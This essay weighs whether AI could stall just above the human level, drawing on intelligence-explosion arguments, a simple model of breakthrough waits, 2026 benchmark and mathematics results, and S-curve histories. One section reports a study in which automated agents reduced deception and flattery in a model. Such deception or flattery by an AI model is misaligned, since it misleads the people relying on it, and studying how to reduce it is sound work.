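# Could AI research stall between human-level and superhuman AI?

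## What would it mean for AI research to stall above the human level?

Several companies aim to build AI that can do people's intellectual work, including AI research. Many forecasts assume that once they succeed, machines far more capable than any person will soon follow, because the new machines will take over improving AI. The opposing argument is that progress past the human level may depend on ideas nobody has had yet, and that adding computing power or automated researchers would not bring those ideas much closer. AI could then stay at about the level of skilled people, or somewhat above it, for years or perhaps decades.

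### Human level, breakthrough, stall

Human-level AI does intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as skilled people do. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, far surpasses the best people, and organisations of people, at nearly all intellectual work. The comparison with organisations matters because a company with one human-level system can run many copies of it. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a Second Thoughts essay from the time of GPT-4, lists advantages these copies would have over human staff: they do not tire or fall ill, and a team that lacks an expert can clone one. Together these advantages might make AIs several times as productive as people of equal intelligence. That would change the economy a good deal, but it would not be superintelligence, just as tripling a laboratory's staff would not make the laboratory superhuman.

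A breakthrough is a new idea that allows improvements that could not come from refining or enlarging the existing method. It often starts a new paradigm, a basic design that a field then improves incrementally. Examples are the jet engine and the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. There is no sharp line between a breakthrough and a refinement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits much of the progress of 2025 to "inference-time scaling", in which a model uses more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. This could count as a new idea or as another way of applying more computing power to an old one, and the choice affects how often AI seems to have needed breakthroughs.

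A stall is a period of years in which the best AI systems improve little. Falling prices alone do not end one. GPT-6.2 Sol, a mid-priced OpenAI model of November 2026, matches the company's September flagship at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). If models kept getting cheaper in this way but the best systems stopped improving, research would have stalled by this definition, even though users would still notice a difference every few months.

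AI ability can also stop rising because people choose to hold it back or because investment runs out. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, safety concerns led OpenAI to abandon the planned rollout of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, and AI executives have jointly called for a slowdown. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, expected a plateau to be temporary whether it came from a loss of investment or a failure of the current method. He also warned that progress afterwards could be explosive, because chips would have kept getting cheaper during the plateau and a new method could use all that extra capacity at once. So even a long stall may only postpone superhuman AI. The dispute is mainly about stalls that come from a missing idea, since neither money nor a change of policy can end those at will.

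Four outcomes need to be kept apart.

| Outcome | What happens | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Stall below the human level | The best systems stop improving while skilled people still do much intellectual work better | Present methods, or the money for them, give out early |
| Stall just above the human level | AI matches skilled people, goes somewhat past them, then improves little for years | Present methods reach about the human level, and the next breakthrough does not come |
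| Slow but steady progress | AI passes the human level and keeps improving without a burst of speed | Research gets harder about as fast as AI adds to the research effort |
| Intelligence explosion | AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating pace, and superhuman AI follows quickly | The added research effort outruns the rising difficulty |

The best-known official scenarios do not cover a stall just above the human level. Bengio and colleagues describe four paths to 2030, taken from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). If progress stalls, the AI of 2030 does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help. One possible cause is a lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs, and the historical analogue is the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960. If progress slows, AI becomes a useful assistant, and the analogue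 is the discovery of antibiotics after its golden era. If progress continues at its recent pace, AI handles many professional tasks that take a person a month. AI matches or surpasses people across cognitive work by 2030 only if progress accelerates. The stall scenario is therefore a stall below the human level, and even the fastest scenario ends at about the point where AI reaches that level.

*Intermediate Superintelligence* comes closer. The title refers to AI that modestly exceeds human ability at almost all economically meaningful tasks, and the essay predicts that this phase will be messy and last for years, "if not decades". This is partly because AI research involves a lot of routine work and waiting for expensive training runs, whether humans or AIs do the thinking.

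### Good's argument and the argument for a stall

The case for an explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines. This would cause an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

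The argument depends on repetition. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes it, one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each has to be better at AI research than its maker. But the gains need not stay large. The paper uses the term recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI) even for cases where the gains soon fizzle out, and it allows that explosive growth may turn out to be the early part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling.

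Another gap concerns the starting point. Good's machine already far surpasses everyone, so a system that merely equals a skilled AI researcher does not meet his definition, and something has to carry AI from one to the other. Good's modern successors usually argue that many human-level AI researchers, working fast, should find the improvements that lead to the ultraintelligent machine. Those who argue for a stall deny that this will reliably work, and their argument has three premises.

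1. Going well beyond the human level needs new breakthroughs.
2. Extra compute (the calculation used to train, test or run AI systems) or extra thinking power does little to hasten breakthroughs.
3. Other technologies have waited decades for theirs.

Conclusion: a long stall after AI reaches the human level is a serious possibility.

The conclusion is modest, because someone could accept all three premises and still expect superhuman AI soon. A breakthrough that nobody can speed up may happen next year anyway. But each premise is open to challenge.

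Premise 1 is partly a claim about history. If AI has advanced mostly through more compute, with few new ideas, then more compute might take it well past the human level without another breakthrough. The premise is also a claim about the shape of progress, because a series of S-curves, one for each paradigm, can look like steady growth until no new paradigm arrives. The premises as stated also don't explain why present methods would stop producing gains just above the human level, when they might as easily stop far below or far above it.

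Premise 2 directly contradicts Good's successors and is probably the crux. The issues include whether more thinking power brings breakthroughs closer at all, and whether AI that does AI research would outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, which several mathematical models of feedback address. *Intermediate Superintelligence* leaves open whether a superintelligent system might be three times as productive as people at AI development or a thousand times. The figure would be near three if progress consists of many small successes that each depend on the results of the one before, and near a thousand if human researchers routinely miss breakthroughs that the existing data would already allow.

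Premise 3 relies on precedents, most often the speed of transport, so its strength depends on how closely those technologies resemble AI. The conclusion also raises the question of whether anyone can predict when a plateau will begin or when a breakthrough will end it.

### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

No stall is visible so far. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a range of tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second, five points above the flagship the company launched in September. It is also the first public OpenAI model rated "high" for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские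 модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

Whether these systems have reached the human level depends on the task. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments in which the player has to work out the rules, September's GPT-6 Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers, Live Science reports. The model scored 99.9% with supporting software specific to OpenAI, but 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software. The benchmark's organisers added that closed puzzles do not capture the open-endedness of the real world. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown claims that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains". The newsletter writer Zvi half agrees in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writing that the model solves extremely hard problems but then has great trouble working out what the user wanted.

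AI models look less capable on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation where she works. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's own index of AI capability, met Epoch's standard for its employees. Even among technical subjects, the leading model varies. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 on the mathematics version of that index but 164 on the software version, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

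"The human level" is therefore a wide range. Machines surpassed people long ago in multiplication and more recently in chess. They are now surpassing them in parts of mathematics, but still can't match them in some of what an ordinary employee does every day. Some forecasters avoid the problem by choosing a narrower milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, uses the "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To stall just above the human level, AI would first have to reach a professional standard in its weak skills, at least those that AI research needs. By then its strong skills would probably be far beyond any person's.

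How fast AI is moving from human-level to superhuman is disputed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examined how much Anthropic's models speed up Anthropic's research. According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times). METR concluded that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the finding on which the stall argument most depends.

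Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He examines the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. He argues that horizons on real research work are far shorter than benchmarks suggest, and that at OpenAI they grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the influential forecasts had implied. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published equally detailed figures, while METR investigated only Anthropic. A model can also become much better at contained tasks while still failing at long, messy ones.

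Measurements may not show whether AI research has stalled. The full title of METR's own November review, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". A test on which the best model scores 99.9% can register almost no further progress, so a flat line on an old benchmark is poor evidence of a stall.

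### What forecasters expect

Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on more than 100 experts, think AI progress could plausibly do anything from plateau to accelerate rapidly up to 2030, and they find "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. They do not expect shortages of energy, chips or data to force a halt before then, because the compute used for the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without reaching hard limits in any of the three, provided that investors keep funding it. Their assessment of AI's abilities dates from 2025, and newer models have made parts of it out of date.

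The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts collected in April and May 2026 from a standing panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record. The survey counted a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

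Those dates are much later than the ones AI companies talk about. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, had already found that the vast majority of the same panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. They also found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a median leaves out a lot of both.

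The panel's forecasts may be too slow. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress than the panel, slightly shortened its timelines in its latest update.

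An AGI date is little evidence about whether research would stall above the human level, because the stall would come afterwards. A smaller study that Bengio and colleagues cite is more relevant. In it, forecasters estimated the probability that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters 8%. For scenarios in which AI already outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects, the forecasters' estimate rose to 18%. This was a pilot study, and it predates METR's finding of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic. Still, the forecasters thought even a threefold acceleration was unlikely to follow from AI that could outperform human researchers. They were not asked how likely progress was to stop.

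## Does more thinking power bring breakthroughs closer?

Good's successors expect that a large workforce of automated researchers would soon find whatever ideas are still needed to build superhuman AI. They would be wrong if having more researchers, or better ones, doesn't bring new ideas much sooner.

### The searchlight argument

Alexander Kruel, who posted on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, made an early argument to this effect in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011). He complained that people who worried about an intelligence explosion treated intelligence as a "cornucopia" that pours out novelty. He compared it instead to a searchlight that falls on "unknown unknowns", the facts and ideas that nobody yet knows to look for. More intelligence makes the light brighter, but the discoveries may also lie farther and farther apart. An explosion requires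 the light's reach to grow faster than these distances, and Kruel saw no good reason to assume that it would.

Kruel also argued that real novelty depends on luck. He granted that intelligence, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, run experiments, copy other people's solutions and skip intermediate designs that would not work. These advantages help with invention inside known concepts. But he wrote that intelligence and evolution both rely on "dumb luck" to find new concepts, which he thought a dramatic improvement in intelligence would need more than almost anything else. Even Einstein was lucky to live when earlier discoveries had prepared the way. Kruel suspected that the noisiness of the human brain helps too, because distraction leads people to ideas that the evidence doesn't favor. He did not think the case for an intelligence explosion justified a probability "easily larger than 1%".

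Kruel's argument is a better reason to ask for evidence than to expect a stall. He had no measurements of how fast the light's reach and the distances grow, so his argument doesn't show which grows faster. A probability as low as 1% needs more support than that. As one example, he asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself to play chess well from the rules alone, but DeepMind's AlphaZero did so in 2017.

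Chess is an easy case, though, because a computer can play a game in seconds and the result is clear. Kruel also pointed out that many abilities depend on slow feedback from the world, and this part of his argument has held up better. An AI researcher with a new design may have to wait weeks for a training run to find out whether it works, and more thinking power does not shorten the run.

A commenter on Kruel's post gave a mathematical reason for the distances to grow. Computer scientists believe that for some problems, the time needed to find the best answer grows extremely fast as the problem gets bigger. Circuit design and memory management both contain such problems, so improvements to hardware and software might soon bring diminishing returns. The commenter admitted that the argument has loopholes, since practical cases may be much easier than the worst ones. The theory is also less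 settled than it was. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that experts have only begun to work out what the result means. If the result holds, some hard problems are easier than theorists assumed, though still hard.

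### Invention as a discrete search

Thane Ruthenis gave another reason why steady effort might not produce breakthroughs, in the discussion of his sceptical forecast *A Bear Case: My Predictions Regarding AI Progress* (2025). He contrasted continuous and discrete search. In a continuous search, small changes can lead from any design to any other, and every design along the way works. Evolution searches this way by altering genomes, and neural network training does so by adjusting millions of numerical settings. Ruthenis thinks the search for new technology is discrete. Nobody reached the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages, or the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT. If he is right, a company could refine today's AI as far as possible without getting any closer to its successor.

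A sudden change of design need not bring a sudden change in performance. Cars were a new kind of machine, yet the cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses for getting around. A new technology usually performs poorly at first, and people switch to it once it is slightly better than the old one. Many unrelated improvements can also add up. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 21 separate innovations cut the training time by a factor of 15. AI is already good at this sort of work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists an experiment in which AI agents searched through training set-ups for the speedrun and beat the human baseline.

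The point about discrete search establishes only that refining a method is different from looking for its replacement, and that success at refinement is weak evidence of success at replacement. Extra researchers might still speed up the search for a replacement. People who worked on gliders and light engines developed the aeroplane, and more of them would presumably have got there sooner. A company with thousands of automated researchers could assign some of them to out-of-favour ideas that human researchers may be reluctant to pursue for fear of hurting their careers.

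### A model of the waits

A small model makes Kruel's comparison exact. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the quantities in it.

Let T be the wait, in years, for the first breakthrough after AI reaches the human level. Research power is the amount of search that the field gets through in a year. Each further breakthrough takes g times as much search as the one before, and each breakthrough multiplies research power by m. The successive waits are then:

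T, T(g/m), T(g/m)², T(g/m)³ and so on.

Kruel uses g for the growth in the distance between discoveries and m for the growth in the reach of the light. These are the results when T is seven years.

| Growth in search needed (g) | Growth in research power (m) | First four waits, in years | Time for all breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7, 4.7, 3.1, 2.1 | 21 years |
| 2 | 2 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | No limit |
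| 3 | 2 | 7, 10.5, 15.75, 23.6 | No limit |
| 2 | 1 | 7, 14, 28, 56 | No limit |

When m is 3 and g is 2, each wait is a third shorter than the last, and the endless series of waits adds up to 21 years, because 7 / (1 − 2/3) = 21. No real field could produce endless breakthroughs in 21 years, because each would need some minimum time for building and testing. If that minimum were one year, the field would produce one breakthrough a year from the sixth onwards. When m is 2 and g is 3, each wait is instead half as long again as the last, so the third breakthrough arrives after 33 years and the fourth takes nearly 24 more. In the bottom row, breakthroughs do nothing to speed up the search for further ones, which is roughly Kruel's picture of discovery by luck.

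All four rows start with the same seven-year wait, so an eventual explosion could still begin with a stall. The length of that stall depends on T, not on g or m, and T depends on how much the automated researchers help. If they multiply the field's research power by ten, a breakthrough that still takes seven years would have taken human researchers alone 70 years. Anyone who expects a long stall therefore has to believe either that the next breakthrough is extremely far off by ordinary standards or that automated researchers would add little to the search.

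Waits also vary by chance. Suppose the missing idea is equally likely to turn up in any month, however long the search has gone on. The waits then follow an exponential distribution, in which the probability of waiting at least t years is e^(−t/μ), where μ is the average wait. The probability of a wait at least twice the average is e^(−2), or about 14%. If the average is seven years, that is the chance that the first breakthrough takes 14 years or more, even if m exceeds g and later waits are shorter. In the top row of the table, the chance that at least one wait lasts that long is about 19%. But the first breakthrough also has about a 13% chance of arriving within a year. A single long or short wait would therefore not prove how much research power matters.

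In the model, all breakthroughs are equally useful, which may be too optimistic. For example, the first might take a year, the second six more months, the third another four and the fourth another three, with each adding only half as much ability as the one before. Breakthroughs would then come faster and faster, but total progress would never reach twice what the first one brought.

### Why more searchers might help

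Even if breakthroughs depend on luck, extra researchers should help, because more attempts should bring more lucky ones. If every researcher has the same small, independent chance of finding the missing idea, ten times as many researchers will find it in a tenth of the time on average. But copies of one AI model may not be independent. They share their training and probably their blind spots, so a thousand copies may try many of the same ideas. If such duplication reduced m from 3 to 1.5 while g stayed at 2, the waits would go from 7 years to 9.3 and then 12.4. Developers can reduce this duplication by using different models or adding randomness. Language models already choose their words partly at random, so this kind of randomness isn't unique to people.

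Another reason to doubt that breakthroughs are accidents is that different people have made the same discovery independently at about the same time. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray brought their telephone designs to the US patent office on the same day in 1876. If these ideas had depended on one person's rare luck, two people would be unlikely to have had them so close together. It seems more likely that earlier work had put the ideas within reach and that somebody would have found them before long. Kruel accepted much of this when he wrote about Einstein.

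It is less clear how much this helps the case for an explosion. If Wallace would have published natural selection without Darwin, Darwin brought it forward by perhaps a few years. Adding a hundred more naturalists in the 1850s might not have brought it forward much further. Automated researchers would make a large difference only if they also sped up the earlier work that makes a discovery possible. They might well do so, because much of that work is ordinary investigation, but some of it may be slow experiments or waiting for better instruments. The famous cases of simultaneous discovery are also a biased sample. Historians notice when two people have the same idea, but there is no list of ideas that one person had by luck and nobody else would have had for a century, or of ideas that nobody has had yet.

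Intelligence can also shorten a search by ruling out bad ideas before they are tested. Someone who can reject 99 ideas out of 100 on paper has to run only a hundredth of the experiments. This matters a good deal in AI research, where a large experiment can be very expensive. But experts may also reject the right idea because it looks wrong to them. Something like this happened with a geometry problem that AI solved in 2026.

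### Problems that people had already stated

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested that people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. The tools for a disproof already existed in another branch of mathematics. Extra thinking power should help most in cases like this, where human experts have overlooked a discovery that existing knowledge allowed.

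AI progress on such problems has been very fast. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had only found existing solutions in the literature, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. By August 2026, AI systems were producing new solutions to problems of this kind. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included solutions to two more Erdős problems, and the company attributed the mathematical arguments to the AI.

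Outsiders learn little about failures from company announcements, so a test with a fixed set of problems is more informative. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes one. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the Erdős problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open, based on their interest and difficulty. An AI must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Five models had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

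Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, mostly with more money. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. It solved one of the five in all six of its attempts, another in all four, and the remaining three in four attempts out of ten. Its 172 attempts at other problems all failed. The successes were concentrated on a few problems that Astra could solve fairly reliably, whereas one would expect them to be scattered over many problems if they were mostly luck. This looks more like Kruel's searchlight than his dumb luck, and repeating the search with the same model solved few additional problems.

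A stronger model did solve more problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through a single OpenAI release that month. The comparison is imperfect because the benchmark requires a model to write its proof in Lean within the budget, which can be a huge task in itself. The formal version of the unit-distance result took 1.2 million lines of code, compared with 18 pages for the ordinary proof. Still, two months is a short time to solve that many hard problems, several of which mathematicians had studied for decades.

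OpenAI released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which contained results from an unreleased model, on 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined it a few days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and claimed results on 372 of them, or about 9%. It claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the others were general proofs, which require an argument.

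It is still unclear how many of these results will hold up. About 42% came with complete proofs in Lean. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that it corrected 14 others. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to publish the problems on which the model failed. That list of more than 3,600 problems would be particularly useful for judging the argument for a stall. It would support the argument if most of the problems seem to need a new concept. If they look much like the ones the model solved, more compute or a somewhat better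 model may be enough.

OpenAI's biggest claims concern the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous maths problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In September the company published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion, which had been unsolved for nearly 90 years. The model took about 88 hours, plus 17 hours for formalisation and checking, according to Mint. Mathematicians are still arguing about the result. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the published paper, although Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, Hindustan Times reports. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, Infobae reports.

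### New concepts

None of this shows that AI produces ideas that start a new field or paradigm. Scientific American reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said of the unit-distance result that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". He thought it had simply executed extremely well.

That admission does little to support the stall argument, however. A breakthrough only has to make possible gains that refining the old method could not, and applying a tool from one field to another can do this. The unit-distance proof is a small example. It used ideas from a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and within a few days related techniques had solved other important problems, according to Quanta Magazine. A fair number of human breakthroughs probably came about the same way, and AI systems that have read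 nearly everything should be well placed to find more.

The Yang–Mills problem gives a better idea of where the limit might lie. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem is to prove both that the theory is mathematically sound and that it has a "mass gap", meaning roughly that it predicts no massless particles. In October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the first half. A committee of five physicists convened by the company accepted the proof on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They checked that the Lean version corresponds to the problem, but they do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language.

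That proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, the physicist who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. He thinks "ten Balabans" would have finished the job by the 1990s. If so, the first half of the problem needed labour more than a new idea, and AI can now supply that sort of labour in bulk. Witten sees no comparable starting point for the mass gap. He guesses, "at the risk of possibly sounding foolish", that a proof is pretty far off.

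The next breakthrough in AI could resemble either half. The research literature may contain plenty of promising programmes that people abandoned because they were too laborious, in which case automated researchers would finish some of them quickly. Or the breakthrough may require something nobody has begun. Witten is only guessing, and after the past year few people should feel sure about what AI will fail to solve. If an AI proved the mass gap without earlier work like Balaban's to build on, that would be strong evidence against the second premise of the stall argument.

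One announcement may already point that way. In November Alpöge, now at Anthropic, said that he had used AI to obtain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of Financial Times reporting, adds that researchers have verified the proof, but this second-hand claim needs better confirmation. Even if the proof is right, it may be stronger evidence that AI can use old concepts than that it can invent new ones. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called it largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people had built.

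It is also too early to say that the AI proofs contain no new concepts, because hardly anyone has fully understood them yet. According to Infobae, Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in The Conversation that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on a favourite problem.

 

According to 72news.ru, OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture spared the number theorist Dongryul Kim some technical difficulties, but he doubts that anyone understands it yet. If the proof contains a valuable new concept, other mathematicians can't use it until someone extracts it.

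Asking a good question is also a form of novelty, but the evidence that AI models can do this is only suggestive. Several mathematicians suspect that the model itself posed some of the questions answered in the October manuscripts. They doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of these questions, because they are so specific or go against what experts believed. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this, according to Infobae.

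### AI research itself

Mathematics is well suited to thinking power because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. Some AI research tasks are similar. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, such as deception and flattery, and scored the results on public benchmarks. The best methods significantly reduced the targeted behaviour and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents with human ideas did not improve the results. So current agents may already have little need for an experienced researcher's hunches when their work can be scored. But the researchers chose failures that the field already knew how to measure, so the study did not test whether agents can notice a new kind of problem.

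Agents did much worse without a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of two and one out of six.

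The agents failed despite proposing directions much like those the human authors had taken, which is a modest case of independent discovery. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and carried on. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all of these faults. However, the sample was only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and stronger models have come out since.

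Both agents also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would not have helped them, but better judgement about when to start again might have. Premise 2 groups compute with thinking power, but these experiments and Astra's 172 failed attempts suggest that the two can have quite different effects. More copies of a researcher who gives up on the best ideas after ten hours may bring a breakthrough only slightly closer. A better researcher could bring it much closer, if present methods can still produce one.

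## How can a stack of S-curves look like steady growth, and when does it flatten?

A field's performance can keep rising through a long wait between breakthroughs, because each breakthrough usually leaves years of refinements to make. Research stalls only if those refinements run out before the next breakthrough comes. People often picture this as a stack of S-curves, one for each paradigm.

### A single S-curve

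The standard S-curve is the logistic function. With a ceiling of 1, and with time x counted from the midpoint of the rise, it is:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The number e is about 2.718. The curve is at 0.018 when x = −4, 0.12 at −2, 0.5 at 0, 0.88 at 2 and 0.98 at 4, so almost all of the visible rise happens within eight units of time. A unit can stand for a month or a decade, and multiplying the function by 100 raises its ceiling to 100.

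The curve rises at a rate of σ(1 − σ), which is the progress made so far multiplied by the progress still available. Early on, nearly all the progress is still available, so the rate nearly equals the progress made so far and growth is almost exactly exponential. The curve rises fastest at its inflection point, x = 0, but its percentage growth rate falls throughout and by that point is half what it was at the start.

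Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, explained why a technology might behave like this. After a breakthrough, researchers build up shared knowledge, such as ways to measure and manufacture the new thing, which makes newcomers more productive. Later, the best ideas have been used and each improvement is harder to make. He compared the process to settling newly opened territory, where early settlers create roads and markets for each other and later ones find the good land taken.

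His figures for the later stage show returns falling sharply, though he admitted that such data are scarce. The first $60 million of research on rayon tyre cord improved its performance by 800%, the next $15 million by another 25%, and the last $25 million by only 5%. Oil refining followed a similar course. The first process for "cracking" heavy oil into petrol cost $92,000 to develop and came into use in 1913. Three later processes cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and each improved the fuel by 22% to 35%. After 1942 the fuel stopped improving, although refiners kept cutting costs. Both examples measure progress against money, not time, so a field can delay the levelling for a while if it keeps raising its spending.

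Real technologies are less regular than the formula. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, followed 25 technologies in six markets and modelled each one as a series of sudden steps of varying size, separated by waits of varying length. This model predicted performance better than the usual smooth S-curves. Technologies with long average waits still improved in large steps, so a long flat stretch doesn't prove that a technology has reached its ceiling. A stall can also end without a new paradigm, as it did for gas-discharge lighting, an example from Sood and Tellis, two of the same researchers. Gas-discharge lighting stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lighting, but after almost 20 years a substantial improvement put it back in front.

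### Kurzweil's paradigms and Sahal's guideposts

The best-known optimistic account of the stack is *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, using 49 machines from across the twentieth century that span five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He argued that each paradigm follows an S-curve, but that a new one takes over as the old one nears its limit, which turns the series into "a continuing exponential". He also found that growth had sped up, with speed per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

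Kurzweil also had a theory of why growth should continue. Better computers help engineers design the next ones, and success attracts more money. In the simplest version of his mathematical model, computing power is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so both grow exponentially. But the model doesn't include separate paradigms, so it can't show what happens if a new one arrives late. It describes growth when handovers go smoothly and gives no reason to expect that they will. His evidence that they will is the historical record of four handovers in about a century.

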